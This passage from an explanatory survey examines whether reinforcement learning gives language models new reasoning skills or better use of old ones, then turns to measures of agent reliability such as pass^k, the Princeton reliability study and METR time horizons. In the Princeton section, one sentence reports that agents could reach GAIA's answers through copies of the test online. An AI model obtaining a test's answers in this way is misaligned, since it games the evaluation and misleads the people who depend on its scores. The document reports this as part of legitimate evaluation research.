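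The same calculation explains why many researchers doubt that reinforcement learning can teach anything new. The algorithm reinforces only what the model has written, so a method that never appears among the model's attempts can't be reinforced.

### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at the same problems. The mathematics tests used four base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one from the Llama family. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its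 trained version at 128 attempts. Programming problems and problems with images gave similar results.

A model can be better at one attempt and worse at 128 if training improves it on some problems and ruins it on others. Consider a test with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 49% | 96% |
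| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern too. After training, models solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more problems they never solved. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

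When the base model overtakes the trained one, it shows that training has made some solvable problems harder to solve. Yue and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models. They found that a base model could solve nearly all the problems its trained version solved on AIME, a mathematics competition. They also found that a base model gave high probability to its trained version's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model already found correct solutions fairly often, succeeding on 23.5% of single attempts and solving all 29 problems within 64 attempts.

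However, an average at large *k* can't support the stronger conclusion, because losses can hide gains. If training makes five problems solvable and ten others unsolvable, pass@256 falls despite the five gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. Training on the hardest problems alone raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier ones could lower it.

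### Better answers without training

If a trained model mostly gives answers that were already probable under its base model, choosing better among the base model's answers should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025) tried this without training in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power before sampling, which favours answers that were already more probable.

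Suppose a base model has a 40% chance of working through the pencil problem and reaching 2,084, a 30% chance of guessing "about 2,100", and a 30% chance of guessing "about 2,000". The fourth powers of these probabilities are 0.0256 for the worked answer and 0.0081 for each guess, so sampling in proportion to them produces the worked answer 61% of the time. Developers more often make sampling cautious by lowering its *temperature*, which applies the power to one token at a time. Both guesses start with "about", so ordinary sampling starts a guess 60% of the time, and low-temperature sampling with the same power would do so 84% of the time.

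Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the procedure by revision. The model writes a stretch of text and rewrites it from a randomly chosen point. Their method then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of the two versions, without checking whether either answer is right. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on a lot of mathematics, the percentages of problems solved were:

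| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's procedure | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On competition mathematics, the procedure achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and lowering the temperature alone achieved two thirds of that gain. The procedure also kept the variety of the base model's answers, so it did not fall behind at large *k*. Since the procedure adds no information about which answers are right, the whole improvement must come from what the base model could already do.

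The comparison is limited evidence against reinforcement learning because the training runs were modest. Each used a single mathematics dataset. One of them lowered the programming score of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%, whereas the sampling procedure raised its original score to 73.2%. Better sampling can match a small training run, but these results don't show that it could match a leading laboratory's training.

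### Knowing how and knowing when

The most direct test of what training changes comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They reasoned that if training mainly teaches a model when to use its skills, a base model should do nearly as well as the trained one once something else controls when it uses them.

To identify the skills, the researchers first collected reasoning written by a trained model and averaged the model's activations over each sentence. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that reconstructs activations from a limited set of components. The final versions had only 5 to 15 components, so each had to represent a common kind of reasoning step. The researchers wanted to capture operations such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal, but they did not define the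 categories themselves. Another language model read example sentences and named each category. For one model, 14 of the 15 names matched labels written by people. When the researchers retrained that model's autoencoder from different random starting values, about 93% of the components reappeared.

The researchers next tried to make the base model take each kind of step. They ran the trained model's text through the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. For each kind of step, they adjusted a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the base model's activations, so that the base model's predictions at those tokens moved closer to the trained model's. A small additional network set the vector's strength.

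Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model generates every token of the answer, while the trained model processes the same text. Only when the two models predict different next tokens do the researchers intervene. They use the trained model's activations to identify which kind of step is due, then add the matching vector to the base model's activations.

With four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed 76% of the gap between base and trained models on average, although the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens. In the largest pair (32 billion parameters), the base model scored 69.5% on grade-school math problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. On competition mathematics, the base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the trained model 95.8%.

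Venhoff and colleagues also tested which parts of the hybrid mattered, using two pairs of models. The full version closed about 77% of the gap, but it closed only 20–28% when they chose the kind of step at random. With random vectors, the hybrids did worse than the base models. Steering at random moments made the smaller model slightly worse and closed 28% of the gap for the larger one. The hybrid therefore needed both an appropriate kind of step and appropriate timing.

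This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning improves invocation, but the 76% average makes the effect look more complete than it is. On the two harder tests, the hybrids for the two largest models closed only 49–60% of the gap. The rest may come from better execution, or from steps that no vector could bring out. The cues also carry more than timing, because each disagreement shows that the trained model would have written something else, and the researchers fitted the vectors to the trained model's choices. A dozen vectors could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of problems, but they could correct poor presentation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training runs mainly improve formatting, so part of the gap the hybrids closed may have had little to do with reasoning.

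*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes other experiments, which divide mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and checking. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made execution more reliable on problems the models already knew how to solve, while poor planning kept them from solving less familiar ones.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found clearer changes in the choice of method. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a base model and from its trained version, and counted the distinct strategies. The base model averaged 3.24 strategies per question, and the trained model averaged 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model used three strategies, including binary search (repeatedly halving the range to be searched), while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. Here training made a method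 that the base model used occasionally the default. "Better use" evidently includes both choosing a method and carrying it out, and the balance probably varies with the task.

### Learning from a stronger model

Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids closed far less of the gap for models trained by *distillation*, which is fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model. The average across four distilled models was only 11%. The researchers concluded that distillation gives a model new kinds of reasoning step, whereas reinforcement learning teaches it to organise those it has. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model even when both were given many attempts (large *k*).

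The contrast is probably less sharp than this. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the 29 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 was also a form of distillation, and it improved the model even though so few texts could hardly teach a full set of reasoning steps. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) reports that *rank-1* changes to a model of the same size recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. A rank-1 change lets each altered part of the network respond to one pattern in its input and push its output in one direction. The result looks more like redirecting existing skills than building new ones, though the changes still involve millions of adjustable numbers. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their low figure for distilled models could partly reflect the limits of their steering vectors.

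Model size explains some of the disagreement. Those 29 solutions did not help the two smaller models in *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* much, if at all. Similarly, Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids closed none of the gap for the two smallest distilled models but nearly 20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A large base model probably already has more of the teacher's methods, so a demonstration can cue it to use them but would have to teach them to a small model from scratch.

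### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Comparisons at large *k* also count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A base model could therefore catch up with a trained one without being able to reason its way to the answers.

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether the base model was guessing. Among the hardest grade-school problems it solved, 24 out of 25 had at least one answer with sound reasoning, as did five out of six AIME problems. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain their programming results, because the code had to pass every test.

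Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions by having another language model judge the reasoning in each one several times. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model all the way to 1,024 attempts on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The two models differed little on two easier mathematics tests, because the base model soon found sound solutions as well. Training brought no improvement on another test, which included many physics problems.

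These results weaken the case against new skills, at least for difficult problems. But the judge had only 8 billion parameters, and it graded reasoning for completeness as well as correctness. That could favour trained models, which tend to spell out more of their working. Wen and colleagues confirmed by hand that the base model often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. They also found that after 180 steps of training on answers alone, their model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

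### Longer training and harder problems

Most early comparisons used short training runs, so a limit they found might not apply to longer ones. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known claim that longer training can overcome such a limit. According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), *ProRL* reported that prolonged training let a model solve tasks that its base model failed even with many attempts. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team also acknowledged a loss of coverage, measured by pass@k.

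Several experiments from 2026 found gains of this kind, mainly where the base model started near zero. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Its pass@1024 fell on most tests, but on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) matched training problems to the limits of the model's ability, and the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which solving the hardest problems in elementary steps exceeded the token limit. The base model never solved these problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved them reliably within 16.

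The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model taken from partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model had first had supervised training on the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1. The paper suggests that the model had already seen the solutions during supervised training, so it had less left to discover through reinforcement learning.

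However, neither a rise nor a fall in pass@1024 proves whether a model has gained a skill. Suppose a solution requires ten choices of method, and a base model makes each one correctly 40% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@1024 is 10%. If training raises the success rate of each choice to 54%, the model solves the problem about once in 470 attempts and its pass@1024 rises to 88%, even though it has learned no new method.

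To tell new skills from better use of old ones, researchers have to look at the steps inside the solutions. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. That isn't strong evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

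In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they had started from, and found 144 physics problems that only the trained model of a pair had solved. Only about five of these (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. In a random sample of steps that seemed new and that a person had confirmed, nine out of ten also appeared in the starting model's answers.

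Yang argues that some of the gain attributed to reasoning comes from finishing within the token limit. Each model can write only a limited number of tokens, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing more often, being right more often among finished answers, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the changes, and the starting models closed most of that gap themselves when given more tokens. With limits that the starting models seldom reached, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four tests.

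This matters for claims about longer training. In Yang's main calculation, the whole physics gain of ProRL v2, a later version of the ProRL model, came from finishing more problems. In a second calculation, limited to problems that both models finished, accuracy did improve somewhat. Most of these models were trained mainly on mathematics, with little physics. The starting models had also already learned to reason through distillation or other training, so Yang's results are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can add to a plain base model.

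These experiments don't settle the question for the largest training budgets. They used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the runs were small by the standards of leading laboratories. A model trained for much longer, on more kinds of problems, would have more opportunities to find a useful method by chance and have it reinforced.

### Combining old skills into new ones

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a new skill comes from an experiment in which researchers knew which skills the model already had. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that change strings of text and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if one function reverses a string and another adds an exclamation mark, applying both in turn to "cat" gives "tac!". The researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter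 Llama model all 25 functions separately. They then used reinforcement learning with the definitions hidden, so the model had to remember what each function did. Finally, they tested it on combinations of functions that hadn't appeared during reinforcement learning.

Training on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. The model reached about 90% accuracy on one function. If combining functions required no further skill, it would have scored about 81% on two and 73% on three, but it stayed below 25% on two and near zero on three. Training only on pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a number puzzle called Countdown, provided the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

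Both the examples and reinforcement learning itself seem to have mattered. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the same pairs, it reached 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions.

For predicting what the model can do, this is a new skill, although one could still call it better use of old ones because the model already knew every function. Working from the inside out and passing each result to the next function is a separate procedure, and the model had shown little sign of having it. The model also used this procedure on longer chains and on a different kind of task.

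Attempts to repeat this with other tasks have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, and found that they usually failed on problems that required two skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found, as Yuan and colleagues did, that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills didn't reliably help with combined tasks.

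*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues more directly. Its models learned to solve single algebra problems, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. Although the models already had all the separate skills, reinforcement learning improved them only if earlier supervised training had included some chains of two.

The starting success rate may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of functions. A model that knows the individual functions can sometimes get these right, so there were successes to reinforce. Chains of three to five produce far fewer successes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also used string functions but trained on chains of four. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the token budget. A supervised warm-up on combinations brought the models to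 about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%.

Training on combined problems also helps with ordinary mathematics and larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second. It then tested them on chains of three, which they had not been trained on. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after the same kind of training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

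## Has reliability kept pace with ability?

An average score of 69% doesn't show whether a model would solve the same problems again, or still solve them if they were reworded. To measure reliability, researchers repeat each task, change its wording or conditions, and ask the model how confident it is. On most of these tests, models have become more reliable since 2024, but usually by less than their average scores have risen, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure.

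### Wrong answers in place of no answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models of different sizes, with different amounts of further training, in several model families. The larger and more heavily trained models answered more questions correctly. But they still failed some questions that people find easy, so users couldn't safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. These models also avoided fewer of the questions they couldn't answer, and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

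Suppose an older model gets 40 questions in 100 right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 70 right, avoids 5 and gets 25 wrong. A user who believes every answer would accept 25 false ones from the newer model, compared with 20 from the older one. But the newer model is right 74% of the time when it answers, against 67% for the older one, so whether it is less reliable depends on the measure used.

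Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such failures happened. CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, evaluates models from early 2026 more systematically. Some of its tasks are impossible because a tool or a piece of information is missing, and the assistant should say so. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of the ordinary tasks, but on only 48% of the impossible ones.

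### Succeeding every time

τ-bench, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k, measures a different kind of reliability. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up orders or flights, and changes a database under a written policy. A program then checks the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, for example, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so Yao and colleagues would estimate pass^3 at 0.4. Every set contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1.

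GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. Pass^8 would have been only 2% if the model had had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. The researchers ran the agent at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, which suggests that much of the variation probably came from the customer phrasing the same request differently.

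They also read 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In 55% of them, the model gave wrong information or got a detail of an action wrong, such as choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange. These look mostly like execution failures. In another 19%, the model handled only part of a request.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most thorough attempt to separate reliability from accuracy. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

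| Dimension | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
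| | Environment | The same, after changes to data formats and tool names |
| | Prompt | The same, after rewording the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
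| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

They published a first version in February 2026, with 14 models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each agent attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed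 it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, renamed fields and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

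Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often didn't, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Consistency scores were 0.77 to 0.90 for the choice of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their order.

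When tools broke, 11 of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their usual accuracy. Rewording tasks without changing their meaning had a larger effect, reducing agents' accuracy by 4% to 24% of its usual level. The drop was larger on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that reads a question slightly differently can start a completely different web search. τ-bench offers few valid actions, so a misreading does less damage.

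### Does the choice of measures decide the result?

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores behind these findings. Sorting the 15 agents by accuracy and averaging within each group gives:

| Agents | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weakest | 24% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
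| Next 5 | 49% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Next 3 | 67% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 strongest | 78% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

As an agent succeeds at a task more often, its outcome consistency falls before it rises. An agent that fails all five attempts at a task scores 1, as does an agent that always succeeds, but an agent that succeeds twice in five scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A model that begins to solve a task it could never solve before therefore loses nearly all its consistency on that task, and regains it only when it succeeds almost every time. Few customers would prefer an agent with 32% accuracy to one with 72%, but Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the first a consistency score of 0.69 and the second 0.58.

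Some of the lack of progress in consistency thus comes from models starting to solve harder tasks. The consistency score is more informative when two agents are equally accurate, because the higher-scoring agent then fails more consistently on the same tasks.

The February version also had a mistake in this formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored zero, as did one that succeeded three times; the corrected scores are 0.36 and 0.04. That version reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, and the corrected range is 55% to 87%, though the models and the harness have also changed. While revising the study, the team also found that agents could access GAIA's answers, for example on websites that host copies of the test, and blocked the routes it found. The overall trend was still slow after both corrections.

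The Brier score has the opposite fault, because it can rise with accuracy alone. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task has a Brier score of 1 − (0.25 × 0.1² + 0.75 × 0.9²) = 0.39 if it succeeds on 25% of tasks, and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%. Its calibration score also rises, from 0.35 to 0.90, but its confidence is still useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

The Brier score, which partly reflects accuracy, accounts for about four fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the weakest and strongest groups, so much of what looks like a gain in reliability could be a gain in accuracy. Not all of it is, because recent Claude models seem to have become less overconfident. Claude Opus 4.7 was even consistently underconfident on GAIA.

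Discrimination doesn't have this problem, because an agent with constant or random confidence scores about 0.5 at any level of accuracy. The most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80%, scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for telling which tasks it had failed. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could identify their own failures even modestly well. This is perhaps the study's most robust negative result, and it makes it hard for a company to use an agent's confidence to decide which cases to send to a human employee.

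Whether the overall gain counts as small also depends on the scale. Reliability rises from 0.72 in the weakest group to 0.86 in the strongest, which halves the shortfall from a perfect score, from 0.28 to 0.14. The error rate falls proportionally more, from 76% to 22%, so reliability still lags, but by less than it appears from the raw scores. Robustness compares an agent only with its own normal accuracy, so even the weakest agents score about 0.93, which leaves little room for improvement.

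The τ-bench results are also noisy. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, the difference between an agent at 83.1% and one at 80.8% is three attempts out of 130. If one task drops from five successes to three, outcome consistency falls by 0.04, as much as we might expect a new model generation to add.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss several ways they could be wrong. They concede that their measures are partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running any experiments. They also consider that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They note that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years,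 but they don't believe this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The main outside criticism is of the single overall score. A review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, points out that a bank and a research assistant would weight the measures very differently, and that correlated measures would count the same property twice. The review also questions the use of self-reported confidence. Rabanser and colleagues defend using it because people who use a commercial model through its standard interface usually have no other measure of the model's confidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends most of the same measures but rejects combining them, and calls for a minimum result on each, set before testing starts. Keeping the measures separate seems better, because consistency, calibration and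 discrimination behave so differently in the Princeton data.

### Newer tests and newer models

Results on τ-bench's successors suggest that consistency catches up once a kind of task becomes easy. On technical support for telephone customers, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. With an average that high, pass^8 can't be lower than about 94%. GPT-4o's pass^8 was below 25% in 2024, though in a different domain.

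Reliability falls again on harder tasks. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) had agents serve a bank's customers using about 700 linked documents. The best models succeeded on only about 25.5% of attempts, and their results deteriorated sharply over repeated trials. Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench tests, later reported a best score of about 37%. It also reports that some lower-scoring models are much more consistent across trials than higher-scoring ones.

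One way to follow consistency across model generations is to divide pass^3 by pass@1, as *SEATauBench* (2026) does. The result has a simple meaning: given that the agent has just succeeded at a task, it is the chance that two more attempts at the same task would succeed as well. The scores on CAR-bench give:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 / pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
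| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

OpenAI's models improved by 22 points on single attempts, but GPT-5.2's successes were no more repeatable than GPT-4.1's. Anthropic's models showed no gain in repeatability until Opus 4.6, whose single-attempt score had hardly changed. These results fit the Princeton finding that ability and reliability can improve separately, and they don't depend on a formula that gives higher scores for consistent failure.

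The best evidence on models from the second half of 2026 comes from programming. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, had engineers write 100 change requests for large codebases that they knew well, and gave seven models five attempts at each. Graders awarded partial credit, and by that average Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%) were statistically tied. Full credit separates them:

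| Model | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 could solve more of the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra was more dependable on those it could solve. Both models are less erratic in ordinary work than in these results, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose final tasks that were difficult for current models, which excluded many that the models would have solved every time.

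## Why do small error rates matter so much on long tasks?

A change request for a large codebase can involve a hundred small steps, such as finding the right file, reading a function, editing a line and running the tests. If one wrong step spoils the result, an agent that is very good at each step can still fail most requests.

### A hundred steps in a row

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

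p × p × … × p = p^n.

In the discussion of nostalgebraist's draft, janus gave the example of a task with 100 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of finishing. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
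| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because the agent's chance of finishing depends almost entirely on *n*(1 − *p*), the average number of mistakes in a run. If that average is one, the agent finishes about 37% of the time, whatever the length of the task.

A smooth improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look like a new ability, as it did with the five-digit sums, which counted as correct only if every digit was right. If three successive models get 95%, 98% and 99.5% of steps right, they complete 0.6%, 13% and 61% of 100-step tasks.

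If a model invokes the right skill on 99% of steps and then executes it correctly 99.9% of the time, it completes 33% of 100-step tasks. Perfect execution would raise this only to 37%, while invoking the right skill 99.9% of the time would raise it to 82%. Failing to invoke the right skill on one step in a hundred is easy to miss in a short test, but in this example it causes most of the failures on long tasks.

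People often cite p^n as a reason for pessimism about long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around and asked how many steps a model can complete with a given probability *s*:

H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% chance of finishing the whole task (*s* = 50%), a model can attempt 69 steps if it gets 99% of steps right, 138 at 99.5% and 277 at 99.75%. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete. On a test of single steps, the gains shrink from half a percentage point to a quarter, so progress seems to be slowing even though the model can do tasks twice as long each time.

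### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve to its results:

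chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

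Kwa and colleagues put o3's 50% horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) adds that agents seemed to fail more often because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked the skills for single steps.

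Horizons have grown quickly since then. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The second estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the collection. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

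METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were skilled contractors new to each project, so a "two-hour task" might take someone who knows the code much less time. Most paid work is also messier than these tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its task collection couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026).

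METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which many users would find more useful than a 50% one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on a few faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99%.

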